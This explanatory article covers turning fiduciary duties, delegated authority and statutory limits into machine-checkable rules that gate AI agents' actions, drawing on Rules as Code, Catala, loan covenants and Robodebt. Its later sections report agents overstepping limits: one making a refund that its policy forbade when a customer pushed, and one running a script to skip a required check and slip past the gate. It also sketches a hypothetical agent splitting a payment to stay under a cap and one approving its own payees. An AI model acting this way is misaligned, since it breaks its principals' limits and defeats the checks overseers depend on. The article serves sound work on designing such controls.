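# Fiduciary duties, delegated authority and statutory limits as machine-checkable constraints on AI systems acting for institutions

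## What fiduciaries, delegates and statutory limits are, and where an AI system fits

Trustees, company boards, banks, investment funds and public bodies handle money and make decisions for other people. They owe duties of loyalty and care, act within authority that others have given them, and must follow limits and procedures set by statute. Some of them now hand part of this work to software. A legal commentary on Mondaq describes businesses experimenting with AI systems that pay invoices, rebalance portfolios and negotiate commercial terms with little human involvement. One way to keep such a system within the law is to write the legal limits as machine-checkable constraints, meaning conditions that software can test against recorded facts to get a definite answer. A bank's limit on loans to one borrower is fairly easy to write this way, a trustee's duty to be prudent is not, and much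 of the law falls between the two.

### Fiduciaries and their duties

A fiduciary is a person or body that holds power over another's interests and must use it for that other's benefit. The trustee of a pension fund is a familiar case. The trustee invests the money, and the members of the fund, who are its beneficiaries, mostly cannot see what the trustee does or judge whether it is any good. Company directors are fiduciaries too, though under the UK's *Companies Act 2006* they owe their duties to the company itself. So are investment advisers in the United States, as the SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) confirms. (The SEC, or Securities and Exchange Commission, is the federal markets regulator.)

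*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) reports two explanations from legal scholarship for why the law imposes fiduciary duties instead of leaving the parties to rely on a contract. The first is that people who entrust their money or health to an expert are vulnerable, and ordinary commercial good faith protects them too little. The second is economic. Nobody can write a contract that covers everything an expert might have to do, so the duties fill the gaps and a court reviews the expert's conduct afterwards. This second explanation suggests that the duties may be hard to automate, since they exist largely because the parties could not write out the instructions in full.

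The duty of loyalty requires a fiduciary to put the beneficiary's interests ahead of its own. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of a buyer who takes $10,000 of someone else's money to purchase 100 widgets, finds them for $9,000, bills $10,000 and keeps the difference. The buyer broke the duty even though the person who supplied the money got the widgets at the agreed price. What a fiduciary must do about a conflict of interest varies with the role. Under the SEC's interpretation, an adviser must either eliminate the conflict or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent. Trust law is often stricter. Under *Duty of loyalty*, a section of Maine's trust code, a beneficiary can have a conflicted deal undone unless an exception applies, such as permission in the terms of the trust or approval by a court.

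The duty of care concerns how well a fiduciary does the work. The West Virginia Legislature's *Prudent administration* requires a trustee to act as a prudent person would in light of the trust's purposes, terms and circumstances, using reasonable care, skill and caution. A UK director must work with the knowledge and skill that anyone doing that job should have, plus any further knowledge and skill they personally have. An accountant on the board therefore has to read the accounts as an accountant would.

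Countries differ on whether a duty of care is fiduciary. The SEC treats care as half of an adviser's fiduciary duty, but according to the explanatory notes to the *Companies Act 2006*, English law does not regard a director's duty of care as fiduciary. The label affects which remedies a court can order, such as making a disloyal director hand over profits, but it matters less to someone designing a check.

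Over time, courts have turned loyalty and care into narrower duties for particular fields. Benthall and Shekman list several: a trustee must not mix trust property with other property, a director must not take the company's business opportunities, and an adviser must keep books and records. These narrower duties are much closer to something software could test.

### Authority, statutory limits and covenants

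Boards and trustees do little of the daily work themselves. They delegate: a principal, meaning the person or institution for whom someone else acts, lets that other person act within limits. In law the person who acts is an agent. DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, takes the test of the agent's actual authority from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's standard summary of US agency law. An agent has actual authority if, at the moment of acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that the principal wants the act done. (A separate doctrine, apparent authority, protects outsiders who reasonably relied on the principal's own signals.)

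The test gives the agent some discretion within a firm limit. Riedl and Desai imagine a principal who tells an agent to send a document overnight, spend at most $100 and make sure it arrives by 10 a.m. One carrier charges $95 and another, recently unreliable, charges $75. Choosing the more expensive carrier is probably within the agent's authority, because a reasonable agent could think that punctuality was worth the extra $20. Paying $150 probably exceeds that authority, and the agent would then owe the principal the extra $50. A mandate is the written record of such limits, covering what the delegate may do, for whom, up to what amount and until when.

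Statutory limits bind institutions whether or not any principal asked for them. Some are numeric caps, such as the maximum share of its capital that a bank may lend to one borrower. Others concern purpose. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, a director may exercise powers only for the purposes for which the company conferred them, and the official *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* (2006) add that what counts as a proper purpose depends on the situation. Others concern procedure. A UK director with an interest in a proposed deal with the company must declare that interest to the other directors before the company enters into the deal. When directors authorise a colleague's outside conflict, the authorisation is valid only if the meeting had a quorum without counting that colleague and the motion would have passed without the colleague's vote.

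The duties and limits apply cumulatively. The notes to the Act give the example of a director who honestly thinks that going beyond what the company's constitution allows would be best for the company. The duty to promote the company's success does not authorise that breach. In logical terms, the limits are mostly joined by "and", so an action that satisfies nine of them and fails the tenth is unlawful.

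Institutions also accept limits through covenants, which are binding promises in a deed, loan agreement or fund document to do something or refrain from it. A company that borrows from a bank may promise to keep its debts below three times its yearly earnings. If it breaks that promise, the bank may be able to demand early repayment. A company that issues bonds often makes similar promises in a trust deed, and a trustee holds them for the bondholders. A fund's documents may promise investors that the manager will not borrow at all. Covenants add limits that are specific to one institution, usually with their own definitions and numbers, and that a counterparty has a reason to enforce. A covenant can also narrow what directors decide. UK directors have a duty to exercise independent judgment, but they do not breach it by following an agreement, properly made by the company, that restricts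 their future discretion.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers call a limit like "at most 10% in one issuer" a rule and a limit like "act prudently" a standard. An issuer is the company or government whose securities the fund holds. A rule's content is fixed before anyone acts. If *h* is the value of a fund's holding in one issuer and *V* is the value of the whole fund, the rule is *h* / *V* ≤ 0.10, which can be checked without forming an opinion of the issuer. A fund worth £200 million that already holds £18 million of one company's shares can use its cash to buy another £2 million. An order for £3 million would take the holding to 10.5% and break the rule.

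Under a standard, the decision-maker must work out what the law demands on the facts of the case, and a court may later disagree. Words such as "prudent" and "reasonable" are open-textured, meaning the law does not settle in advance how they apply to new situations.

A rule is convenient but can give the wrong result. A fund could put 9% of its money into each of ten property developers in the same city and pass the 10% test on every holding, though few people would call the result prudent. The same rule might stop a purchase that a careful manager would be right to make. This is the usual argument for standards, and the SEC relied on a version of it in 2019. It received more than 150 comment letters on its draft interpretation, and some commenters asked for rule text instead. The SEC declined, reasoning that broad principles let advisers meet the duty in the context of their own services.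 The UK government took a similar view of directors' duties, which its notes to the Act describe as a code of conduct that "does not tell them in terms what to do".

Anyone sorting law into what software can and cannot check has to do it phrase by phrase, because a single section of a statute may contain both. Under Maine law, a trustee who sells trust property to a spouse, sibling, parent or descendant is presumed to have a conflict of interest. Software can test for that if it has a list of the trustee's relatives. The presumption also covers sales to any business in which the trustee has an interest that "might affect the trustee's best judgment", which no register records. A different subsection allows certain dealings, such as paying the trustee reasonable compensation, if they are "fair to the beneficiaries".

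### Whose duty it is when an AI system acts

The word "agent" is confusing here because it has two meanings. A legal agent is a person whom a principal has authorised to act and who has agreed to do so. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as a payment system or a trading account. DeMott, writing around 2006 about simpler programs, explained that software cannot be a legal agent because only a person, including a corporation or a government, can hold rights and owe obligations. In agency law, a program is an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. An employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee had gone off on a frolic of their own, but this defence is not available to a user whose program malfunctions, even if nobody foresaw the malfunction.

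AI agents are far more capable than the programs DeMott had in mind, but their legal status has not changed. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) states that AI systems are not currently legal actors with duties of their own. The Mondaq commentary finds no US statute or commercial code provision that recognises them as such. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. According to the law firm Freshfields, the final statement of July 2026 starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable, so responsibility must fall on people and companies.

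A fund that uses an AI agent to place trades keeps every duty it had before, and a constraint in the agent's software implements a duty that the fund owes. Benthall and Shekman likewise define Fiduciary AI as AI that upholds the fiduciary duties of its operator. They would have the designer first establish the context in which the system acts and then identify its principals, who may not be the people giving it instructions. A pension fund's staff operate its AI agent, but the fund owes its duty of loyalty to the members, so an agent that obeyed the staff perfectly could still put the fund in breach. Proposals to make AI developers fiduciaries would add another party that owes duties, but the software itself would still owe none.

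This arrangement arguably works less well once the system has real discretion. The Mondaq commentary gives the example of an instruction to "maximize yield", which a system may pursue through a strategy that neither user nor developer had considered, leaving a court to decide whether the user authorised it. The usual remedies are also weaker. Riedl and Desai note that human agents restrain themselves partly because they face financial and criminal penalties. Software does not face them, and nobody can recover the courier's extra $50 from a program. Kolt (2026) doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will be effective for AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale.

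These are reasons to put limits into the system before it acts. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) propose treating agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, which engineers satisfy by whatever technical means work best. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues distinguish two levels of assurance engineers might aim for, probabilistic specifications and formal guarantees. Training a model to behave loyally provides the probabilistic kind. A machine-checkable constraint can provide firmer assurance, but only about the condition it tests.

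### What a machine-checkable constraint needs

A machine-checkable constraint needs a formal condition, precise enough for software to compute whether it holds. It also needs recorded facts to test the condition against, and a point in the process where the result can change what happens. The software at that point is a gate, which allows the action, blocks it or refers it to a person.

A hypothetical charity runs a winter shelter. Its board lets an AI agent pay invoices from approved suppliers, up to £5,000 each and £20,000 in any month, using money that donors gave only for the shelter. In late January the agent proposes to pay £4,200 for heating repairs. The gate runs five tests before the instruction goes to the bank.

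| Condition | Record | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The payee is an approved supplier | Supplier list | Yes |
| The payment is at most £5,000 | Invoice for £4,200 | Yes |
| January's payments, including this one, total at most £20,000 | Ledger showing £16,500 already paid | No, the total would be £20,700 |
| The expense is for the shelter | Purpose code on the purchase order | Yes |
| No director has a declared interest in the payee | Register of interests | Yes |

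One condition fails, so the gate holds the payment and refers it to the treasurer, who has authority to approve spending above the monthly limit. If the software had run the same tests overnight on payments the bank had already made, it would have produced a useful report but would not have stopped any of the payments.

The gate's answers can be no more reliable than the records it reads. The purpose code is "shelter" because a staff member decided that the repairs belonged there, so a person had already made the legal judgment when the gate read the code. The register lists the interests that directors have declared. UK law treats directors as aware of interests they ought reasonably to know about, but the gate cannot find an interest that nobody entered. If the register did show an interest, the gate would have to read both the minutes of the board's vote and the terms of the constitution,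 because directors of a charitable company can authorise a conflict only where its constitution allows it.

The five tests also don't check whether £4,200 was a sensible price, or whether the charity should have replaced the boiler years ago. The directors still owe care on those questions. The agent might also propose to pay £3,500 now and £700 in February. January's total would then be exactly £20,000, and both payments could pass every test in the table. If someone foresees this problem, the board could add a condition that the agent must pay each invoice in full or not at all.

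## Turning legal text into rules a computer can run

The charity's board could give its AI agent clear limits because it wrote them with software in mind. Legislators and lawyers write statutes and trust deeds for people to read, so someone has to translate the text before a gate can test anything against it.

In 1986 Robert Kowalski and colleagues at Imperial College London published parts of the British Nationality Act as a logic program. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one of the earliest and most influential efforts of its kind. A rule in such a program reads much like the section of the Act it encodes. For example, a person is a British citizen if they were born in the UK after the Act took effect and one of their parents was a citizen or settled there at the time of the birth. A user enters the facts of a birth, and the program works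 out whether citizenship follows from them.

Governments and researchers now call this work Rules as Code. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) reports that people used to treat it as a largely literal translation, and that recent research questions the value of that approach. Much of the difficulty lies in deciding what the legal text means.

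### Default rules with exceptions

Statutes usually state a general rule and then take part of it back. Catala, a programming language that Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko designed for law, copies that arrangement. Its basic expression, as Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, set it out, is

(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ | *j* := *c*)

where *c* is the result of the general rule, *j* is the condition for applying it and each *e* is an exception. The computer looks at the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, its value is the answer. If none applies and *j* is true, the answer is *c*. If two or more apply, the program returns a conflict error, and if none applies and *j* is false, it returns an empty result. Heydari and Leowald interpret a conflict as an ambiguity in the statute and an empty result as a gap in it, though either could also be the coder's mistake.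 In both cases a gate can refer the action to a person instead of guessing.

A US tax rule makes a convenient example because nearly all of it is arithmetic. Taxpayers can deduct the state and local taxes they have paid, up to a cap. For 2025 the cap was $40,000. It fell by 30 cents for every dollar of income above $500,000, but never below $10,000. (Married people who file separately get half of each figure.) In pseudocode that follows Catala's structure, the rule for everyone else is:

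```
cap
  general rule:   40,000
  exception A:    if income > 500,000
                  then 40,000 - 0.30 × (income - 500,000)
  exception B:    if income > 600,000
                  then 10,000
                  (B overrides A)

deduction = the smaller of cap and state and local taxes paid
```

The coder first chooses the provision and the version in force on the relevant date. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) found that using the previous year's law changed the tax due by at least 1% on half of a set of US returns.

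The code also has to follow the law's definitions. "Income" in this rule means modified adjusted gross income, which adds back certain foreign earnings that ordinary adjusted gross income leaves out. *Law and Order* (Han, Takashima et al., 2026) includes a machine-generated version of the rule that uses the ordinary figure, with a comment treating the two as roughly the same. They are for most people, but someone with $480,000 of ordinary adjusted gross income and another $100,000 of excluded foreign pay has a cap of $16,000 under the law and $40,000 under that code. Testing the code on returns from people who never worked abroad would not reveal the error. A bank's lending limit raises a similar problem, because the coder has to decide when companies that share an owner count as one borrower.

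Writing the general rule means replacing ordinary connecting words with logical ones. *The Legislative Recipe* (Ma and Wilson, 2021) recounts how the legal scholar Layman Allen puzzled over "unless" in a US patent statute. "*y* unless *x*" could mean only that *y* holds when *x* is absent, or it could also mean that *y* fails when *x* is present. In 1957 Allen analyzed a section of the Uniform Sales Act on when a seller may rescind a sale and found eight possible readings of its logic. Courts tended to adopt only one because other sections of the Act supported that reading, so a coder who read the section alone would have had little basis for choosing among the eight.

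Next the coder adds the exceptions and ranks them. At an income of $700,000 both A and B apply, and A alone would produce a cap of minus $20,000. If the coder had not specified that B overrides A, the program would return a conflict error. If the coder had limited the general rule to single and joint filers and forgotten married people who file separately, the program would return an empty result for them.

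Each input then needs a data source. Income and filing status come from elsewhere on the return. The taxes paid come from bills and receipts, but someone may first have to decide whether a charge is legally a tax. A town's charge for collecting rubbish, for example, could be a tax or a fee, and only a tax is deductible.

Testing comes last, ideally with expected answers from someone who did not write the code. For example, a taxpayer with an income of $550,000 who paid $32,000 in state and local taxes should get a deduction of $25,000. Incomes just below and just above $500,000 and $600,000 are also worth testing, because mistakes tend to occur there.

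Writing rules out this carefully can expose errors in software already in use. Merigoux and colleagues encoded France's family benefits in Catala, and Heydari and Leowald report that this revealed a bug in the benefit agency's program. Bae instead says that the Catala version matched the official simulator and revealed that OpenFisca, another encoding of tax and benefit law, had left out a rule.

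### A loan covenant as a state machine

Unlike the deduction, which depends only on one year's figures, a covenant often depends on past events and their order, so it needs a different kind of program.

*Contract as Automaton* (Flood and Goodenough, 2015) argues that a well-written financial contract is a finite-state machine. At any moment the relationship between lender and borrower is in exactly one of a fixed list of states, and each event either moves it to another state or leaves it unchanged. Formally, the machine consists of a finite set of states *Q*, a finite set of events Σ, a transition function δ: *Q* × Σ → *Q*, a start state and a set of end states.

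They demonstrate this with a short loan agreement. A bank lends $1,000, and the borrower repays $550 after one year and $525 after two. The borrower also covenants to pay its state and federal taxes on time. Reduced to four states, that covenant works like this:

| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | The borrower misses a tax payment | In breach |
| In breach | The lender gives notice | In cure period |
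| In cure period | The borrower pays the tax and tells the lender | Compliant |
| In cure period | Two days pass without a cure | In default |

Once the borrower is in default, it must immediately pay everything it still owes, which is $1,075 if it has made neither payment. A program that tests only whether the borrower has paid its taxes would declare a default too early, because the contract gives the borrower notice and two days to fix the problem. The lender also needs a way to learn of a missed tax payment, which will not appear in its own ledger.

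The full machine has 27 states and 20 events. It stores only its current state, so any past event that still matters needs a state of its own. Flood and Goodenough regard this as good discipline for people who draft contracts. It also makes omissions easy to find. For example, the borrower might miss a tax payment on 31 May 2015, the day before the first repayment is due, and the lender might give notice on 1 June. In their transition table, the due date has no effect while the machine is handling the tax breach. When the borrower pays the tax on 2 June, the machine returns to the state in which the first repayment is not yet due, although the due date has passed. Flood and Goodenough say they assumed for simplicity that defaults do not happen at the same time, and that extra states would handle those that do, so someone encoding a real loan would have to add those states.

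A lawsuit moves the machine from any state to an end state called litigation, where the court's decision replaces the machine's calculation. For example, the parties may disagree about whether the tax was due at all, which no event on the list can settle.

### When different people encode the same law

An encoding records somebody's reading of the law, so it matters whether another competent person would have produced the same encoding. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) compares two small experiments that tested this, its own and an earlier Australian one. Both involved encoding sections of Australia's Copyright Act in Defeasible Deontic Logic. This language has operators for obligation, permission and prohibition, and it ranks rules to decide which applies when two conflict. For example, a rule that permits fair dealing for research outranks the rule against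 copying.

In the earlier experiment, three legally trained coders first encoded some sections alone, then met to agree on a list of key terms and encoded other sections separately. In the 2025 experiment, two groups of four law students in Dhaka encoded some sections with training and monitoring, and then others on their own. The researchers measured how much of the encodings matched, both as written and after tidying up or matching pieces that differed only in wording.

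| Conditions | Matching terms | Matching rules | Matching rules after adjustment for wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three coders, working alone | 4% | 0% | 17% |
| Three coders, after agreeing on key terms | 58% | 1% | 39% |
| Two groups, working independently | 47% | 18% | 38% |
| Two groups, with training and monitoring | 89% | 87% | 97% |

Some of the disagreement is harmless. One coder may treat "research or study" as a single term while another splits it in two, and both programs can still reach the same result. But in every condition except the last, most of the rules remained unmatched even after adjusting for wording. The 97% is hard to interpret because the same teachers supervised the groups, which were working on different sections from the ones they later did alone. With so few coders, the exact percentages don't mean much. Two groups can also agree on a rule that a court would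 reject.

*Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) examines whether encodings of law are correct. The researchers asked fifteen teams to turn an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into a tool that would tell ordinary people how the law applied to them, and recorded more than 100 hours of their work. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a senior law student. Most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice and made the law look stricter than it is, even when the team included a law student, and the participants did not notice the errors. These were students working on a short task, and a bank's compliance department should do better. Still, the result counts against the common advice that adding a lawyer to the team will fix the translation, because the law students and programmers approached the text so differently that they often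 failed to pass on what they knew.

### Language models as translators

Encoding law by hand is slow. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* repeats an anecdotal estimate that a proficient coder can encode four or five pages of law a day. Han and colleagues note that the US government's former Direct File system, which let people file tax returns online, took more than two years and $16 million to build. Autoformalisation, in which an AI model translates ordinary text into a formal language, is appealing because it could reduce this work.

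Heydari and Leowald cite an experiment in which Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger gave GPT-4.1 a few examples and asked it to translate French tax law into Catala. The resulting code was syntactically valid 88.8% of the time. This figure is often used to show how well such translation works, but it measures only whether the code obeys Catala's grammar. A program that sets a cap at the wrong amount, or attaches an exception to the wrong rule, can still be syntactically valid.

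*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) reports that GPT-4, now an old model, translated four legal statements into formal rules. Three of the translations ran and looked correct but encoded the wrong rule. Two of those three put obligations on the wrong people, even though the code comments in one of the two described the right outcome.

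Heydari and Leowald propose to pass each translation through a verifier, a small program that checks it for type errors, conflicts and gaps. If the translation passes, its answers are guaranteed to follow from the encoded rules. But a verifier that checks only the code cannot establish whether those rules match the statute. Somebody has to check that by comparing the translation's answers with correct ones.

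In October 2026, Han and colleagues had seven models translate US tax forms and their official instructions into code, with a separate function for each box. The models produced more than 10,000 lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs that developers have also used to check the actions of AI agents. The researchers compared three ways of producing the code. In direct translation, the model writes the program once. In self-debugging, the model revises its program after receiving the results of running it on sample returns. Their own method compares the program's value for every box with the value in a human-written return, then has the model rewrite only the functions that gave wrong values. The final test used returns that accountants had written independently and that were not given to any model during the work.

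| Model | Direct translation | Self-debugging | Box-by-box repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.5% | 75% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage is the share of returns on which every value was correct. GPT-6 got only 38% of returns right when it worked out the tax directly, without writing a program, and 66% when it could also search the web. The gap between the models working directly and the programs is slightly uncertain, because the two may not have been tested on the same returns. Han and colleagues say they used 51 test returns, but the percentages fit 50 returns for the models working directly and 40 for the programs.

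The system scored 100% on returns it had never seen, an impressive result that would not have been possible a year or two earlier. The result seems to come mostly from the stronger model and from running the code on worked examples. Box-by-box repair beat ordinary self-debugging with only one of the seven models and did worse with three.

Tax forms are also among the easiest legal texts to encode. Officials have already settled most of the statute's ambiguities and written instructions for ordinary taxpayers, and the sample returns give the right value for each box. A pension trustee who wants to encode an investment power from a 1987 trust deed has no such instructions and probably no worked answers.

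### Testing against what happened

When there are no worked answers to test an encoded rule against, the person checking it has often read the same legal text as the person who wrote it, and may have misread it in the same way. Bae avoided this problem for one Korean rule, which decides whether a firm counts as a small or medium enterprise and so qualifies for certain tax, finance and procurement benefits. Listed companies state their status in every annual report, which gave Bae 10,901 yearly records to compare with an encoded version of the rule.

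Bae's first encoding matched 83–86% of the records, and adding one transitional provision raised this to 89–90%. Korea had changed its size test in 2015, and the provision let firms that qualified under the old test keep their status until 31 March 2018. The provision is in the decree's addenda, not in the main text of the statute, so even a careful translation of that text would have misclassified those firms for three years.

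Lawyers can read the same disputed provision as either giving these firms a further three-year grace period after March 2018 or denying it. Bae encoded the second reading. The two readings gave different answers for 189 of the yearly records, and the companies' own statements matched Bae's reading in 130 of them. This is decent evidence of how companies understood the law, but companies can be wrong, and only a court could settle the question. The same caution applies to the remaining tenth of the records, where the mistake may be Bae's or the company's.

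Bae also gave four language models different selections of the legal text and had them write versions of the rule. Supplying the right provisions seemed to help more when Bae graded the results against Bae's own encoding than against the companies' records. Part of that difference follows from how Bae set up the comparison, but it is still a reason to be wary of any accuracy figure that comes from comparing a model's rule with the tester's own reading of the law.

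Sometimes the statute itself supports two answers. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) gives an example from section 121 of the US tax code, which lets people exclude part of the gain on selling their home. A husband has lived in a house since 1996, his wife moves in when they marry in January 1999, and they sell it a year later because her job has moved. For such couples, the section reduces the dollar limit in one paragraph or another, "whichever is applicable", without making clear which one is. On one reading, the couple can exclude $500,000. On the other, they can exclude $375,000, which is $250,000 for him plus $125,000 for her, because she has lived there for one of the required two years.

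GPT-4o detected the inconsistency under only one of three prompting strategies. The researchers then used GPT-5 to help encode both readings in Prolog, a logic programming language, and the program reliably flagged cases in which the readings diverged. This worked because the researchers already knew about both readings; the tax scholar Sarah Lawsky had found the problem earlier. Tax regulations have since settled it in favour of adding up the separate limits, so an encoding based on the statute alone would flag a conflict that no longer exists in practice. The method is more useful for finding every situation in which a known ambiguity matters than for discovering new ambiguities.

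### Open texture

A regulation or test case could in principle settle the question in each of these examples. But the philosopher H.L.A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general words always leave some questions open. His example was a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars, which fall within what Hart called its core of settled meaning. Around the core is a "penumbra of doubt" that includes bicycles, toy cars and a tank on a war memorial. Nobody decided about the tank when they wrote the rule, so a judge has to use discretion. Words such as "prudent" and "reasonable" are open-textured in the same way.

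A coder can write *vehicle = has wheels and a motor* and get a definite answer for every object in the park. Nothing in the output will mark the tank as a harder case than a car.

Researchers disagree about whether better AI models will solve this problem. Chaudhri and colleagues say that recent models extract structured rules from regulations much more reliably than earlier ones, which needed extensive checking by experts. Heydari and Leowald think that a meaningful part of the law, such as deadlines and tax calculations, leaves no room for competing interpretations. For the rest, they think software can check the structure of legal arguments, for example by confirming that a court's balancing test has considered every affected right. They also expect the area of doubt to shrink as courts decide more cases, drawing on the work of the philosopher John Horty. Suppose a court has held that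 a moped is a prohibited vehicle because the danger its speed poses to pedestrians outweighs its use for recreation. That ranking of reasons also covers a motor scooter. An ambulance involves a reason that the court has never weighed, so the next court remains free to decide either way.

Bae's comparison data from Germany suggest why some standards are hard to encode. German hospitals may perform certain procedures only if they meet a minimum yearly volume, but a hospital below the threshold can keep its entitlement unless the insurers have "justified substantial doubts". Over the years Bae studied, the share of hospital sites below the threshold that were still entitled rose from 34% to 64%. A program that tested only the threshold would have refused all of these sites, and one trained on the early decisions would have been too strict about the later ones.

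Better models remove translation errors, as the tax results show, and a good enough model might predict how a court would classify the tank. But once somebody compiles a prediction about an undecided question into a condition that returns true or false, it no longer looks like a prediction. This problem may even get worse as models improve, because people check work less carefully when it is fluent and usually correct. If many institutions rely on the same model, they will also tend to adopt the same reading without knowing that another was available. A public body also risks fettering its discretion, which means unlawfully binding itself in advance to a fixed rule where the law requires a judgement in each case.

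A sensible encoding takes a person's judgement on each open-textured term as an input. The coders in the Australian copyright project put an asterisk beside each term that needed human interpretation. A gate would send any action that depends on such a term to someone with authority to make the judgement.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much damage an encoding can do even when the law is fairly clear. Under Australian welfare law, a person's entitlement depended on their income in each fortnight. The scheme, which began in 2015, compared welfare records with income data from the tax office to find people the government might have overpaid. The tax data often covered a whole year. Where officials lacked fortnightly figures, the system divided the yearly income evenly across 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

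For example, someone might earn A$26,000 in a year by working 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each, and claim benefits in the other 13, when they earn nothing. Averaging records an income of A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150. The person is entitled to the full A$600 in every fortnight without work, so they owe nothing. But with a recorded income of A$1,000, the formula gives only A$175, so the system calculates an overpayment of A$425 in each of those 13 fortnights and issues a demand for A$5,525.

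The arithmetic in that calculation is correct, but linking the input to a data source replaced the amount the statute required with an average. The two match only for people with steady earnings, and most people who move on and off welfare during a year don't have steady earnings. A single test case with uneven earnings would have exposed the error.

The government raised hundreds of thousands of wrongful debts and settled a class action for more than A$1.8 billion. A Royal Commission reported on the scheme in July 2023, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites its report as a documented case of automated decisions causing harm at scale without adequate legal control. The programmers were not solely to blame. Escher and colleagues cite research that attributes the design to a wish to be "tough on welfare" and to reduce spending, and note that the scheme's developers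 could have followed standards that lawyers and officials had put forward.

A financial institution could make the same kind of substitution without meaning to. If the law requires a fund to keep its borrowing below a limit at all times, but the fund's gate checks only the month-end balance, the gate will approve unlawful borrowing during the month.

### Publishing code with the law

If institutions encode the same statute separately, each may make different mistakes. Some supporters of Rules as Code therefore want governments to draft a machine-readable version alongside the legislation and publish both. Drafting them together could also improve the statute, because a drafter who has to encode which of two exceptions takes priority will notice if the text leaves that out. Denmark's related policy of "digital-ready" legislation aims for laws that officials can administer digitally.

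It is hard to decide whether the legal text or the code should prevail when they differ. Wiles favours writing law as code from the start where it can be formalised. Chaudhri and colleagues would keep the ordinary text as the authoritative source and treat code as a supporting tool. Their position fits better with how courts work. In Australia, for example, only a court can conclusively interpret a statute, so an agency's encoding is one reading of the law even if the agency publishes it on an official website. If a legislature made the code authoritative, any bug in it would be law until the legislature amended it.

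Even as a supporting tool, official code would give banks and trustees a common starting point and spare them much duplicated work. It would also spread any error to all of them at once. Institutions would want to know whether relying on the code was a defence, and the legislature could specify this in the statute.

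## Checking each action before it takes effect

An encoded rule constrains an AI agent only if software applies it after the agent decides to act and before the action takes effect. This check usually happens at the tool call. To move money, for example, a language model has to issue a structured request, such as *pay(supplier, £4,200)*, which other software carries out. A program called a gate intercepts the request, reads its parameters and looks up whatever else the rules depend on, such as the ledger or earlier calls in the same session. It then checks all of this against the policy before the request goes any further.

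A refusal doesn't have to end the task. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a gate that returns a short message identifying the broken rule and the step the agent skipped. An agent that tries to issue a refund too early is told to check the refund policy first, and can then take the steps in the right order.

### Why the check sits outside the model

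Putting the rules in the model's instructions is simpler than checking each action, but the model may break them. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-service agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose instructions allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. When a simulated customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to PayPal and threatened to complain, the agent tried to make it. On 17 retail tasks designed to provoke violations, the same model followed the policy about 24% of the time.

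That model is more than a year old, and its successors probably do better. But a model receives its rules and the customer's arguments as text in the same conversation, so a good enough argument may always get it to break the rules. A program that compares two account numbers does not have this weakness.

A separate gate also makes it easier to change models. Xiao and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that develops such gates, tested agents on written procedures from seven fields, including banking. With the procedure in its prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash held back on 94% of the tasks that the procedure forbade, while the cheaper Flash-Lite did so on 45%. With the gate, the figure was 98% for both.

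Computer scientists call a program of this kind a reference monitor. The slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* trace the idea to Anderson in 1972 and list three requirements: the monitor must get control at every event the policy covers, block violations, and be impossible to tamper with.

The first requirement is hard to meet because there may be many routes to the same effect. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure of this kind in tests of its own gate, also called VIGIL. The policy required an integrity check between writing an archive and deleting the original file. The agent ran a script that did both without the check, and the gate received only a single call to run a script. A charity that puts a gate in front of its payment tool has the same problem if the agent can also log in to the bank's website. It is safest if only the gate holds the bank credentials,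 so that the bank rejects instructions sent any other way.

Tampering can also be indirect. An agent that cannot edit the policy but can add names to the list of approved suppliers can approve its own payees.

### Rules about one request and rules about a sequence

The simplest policies judge each request separately. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services, works this way. Li and colleagues explain that a Cedar policy decides whether a principal (whoever makes the request, here the AI agent) may perform an action on a resource, given certain attributes. That covers a rule such as "this agent may pay approved suppliers up to £5,000". It can also cover a monthly limit if other software keeps the running total and supplies it as an attribute.

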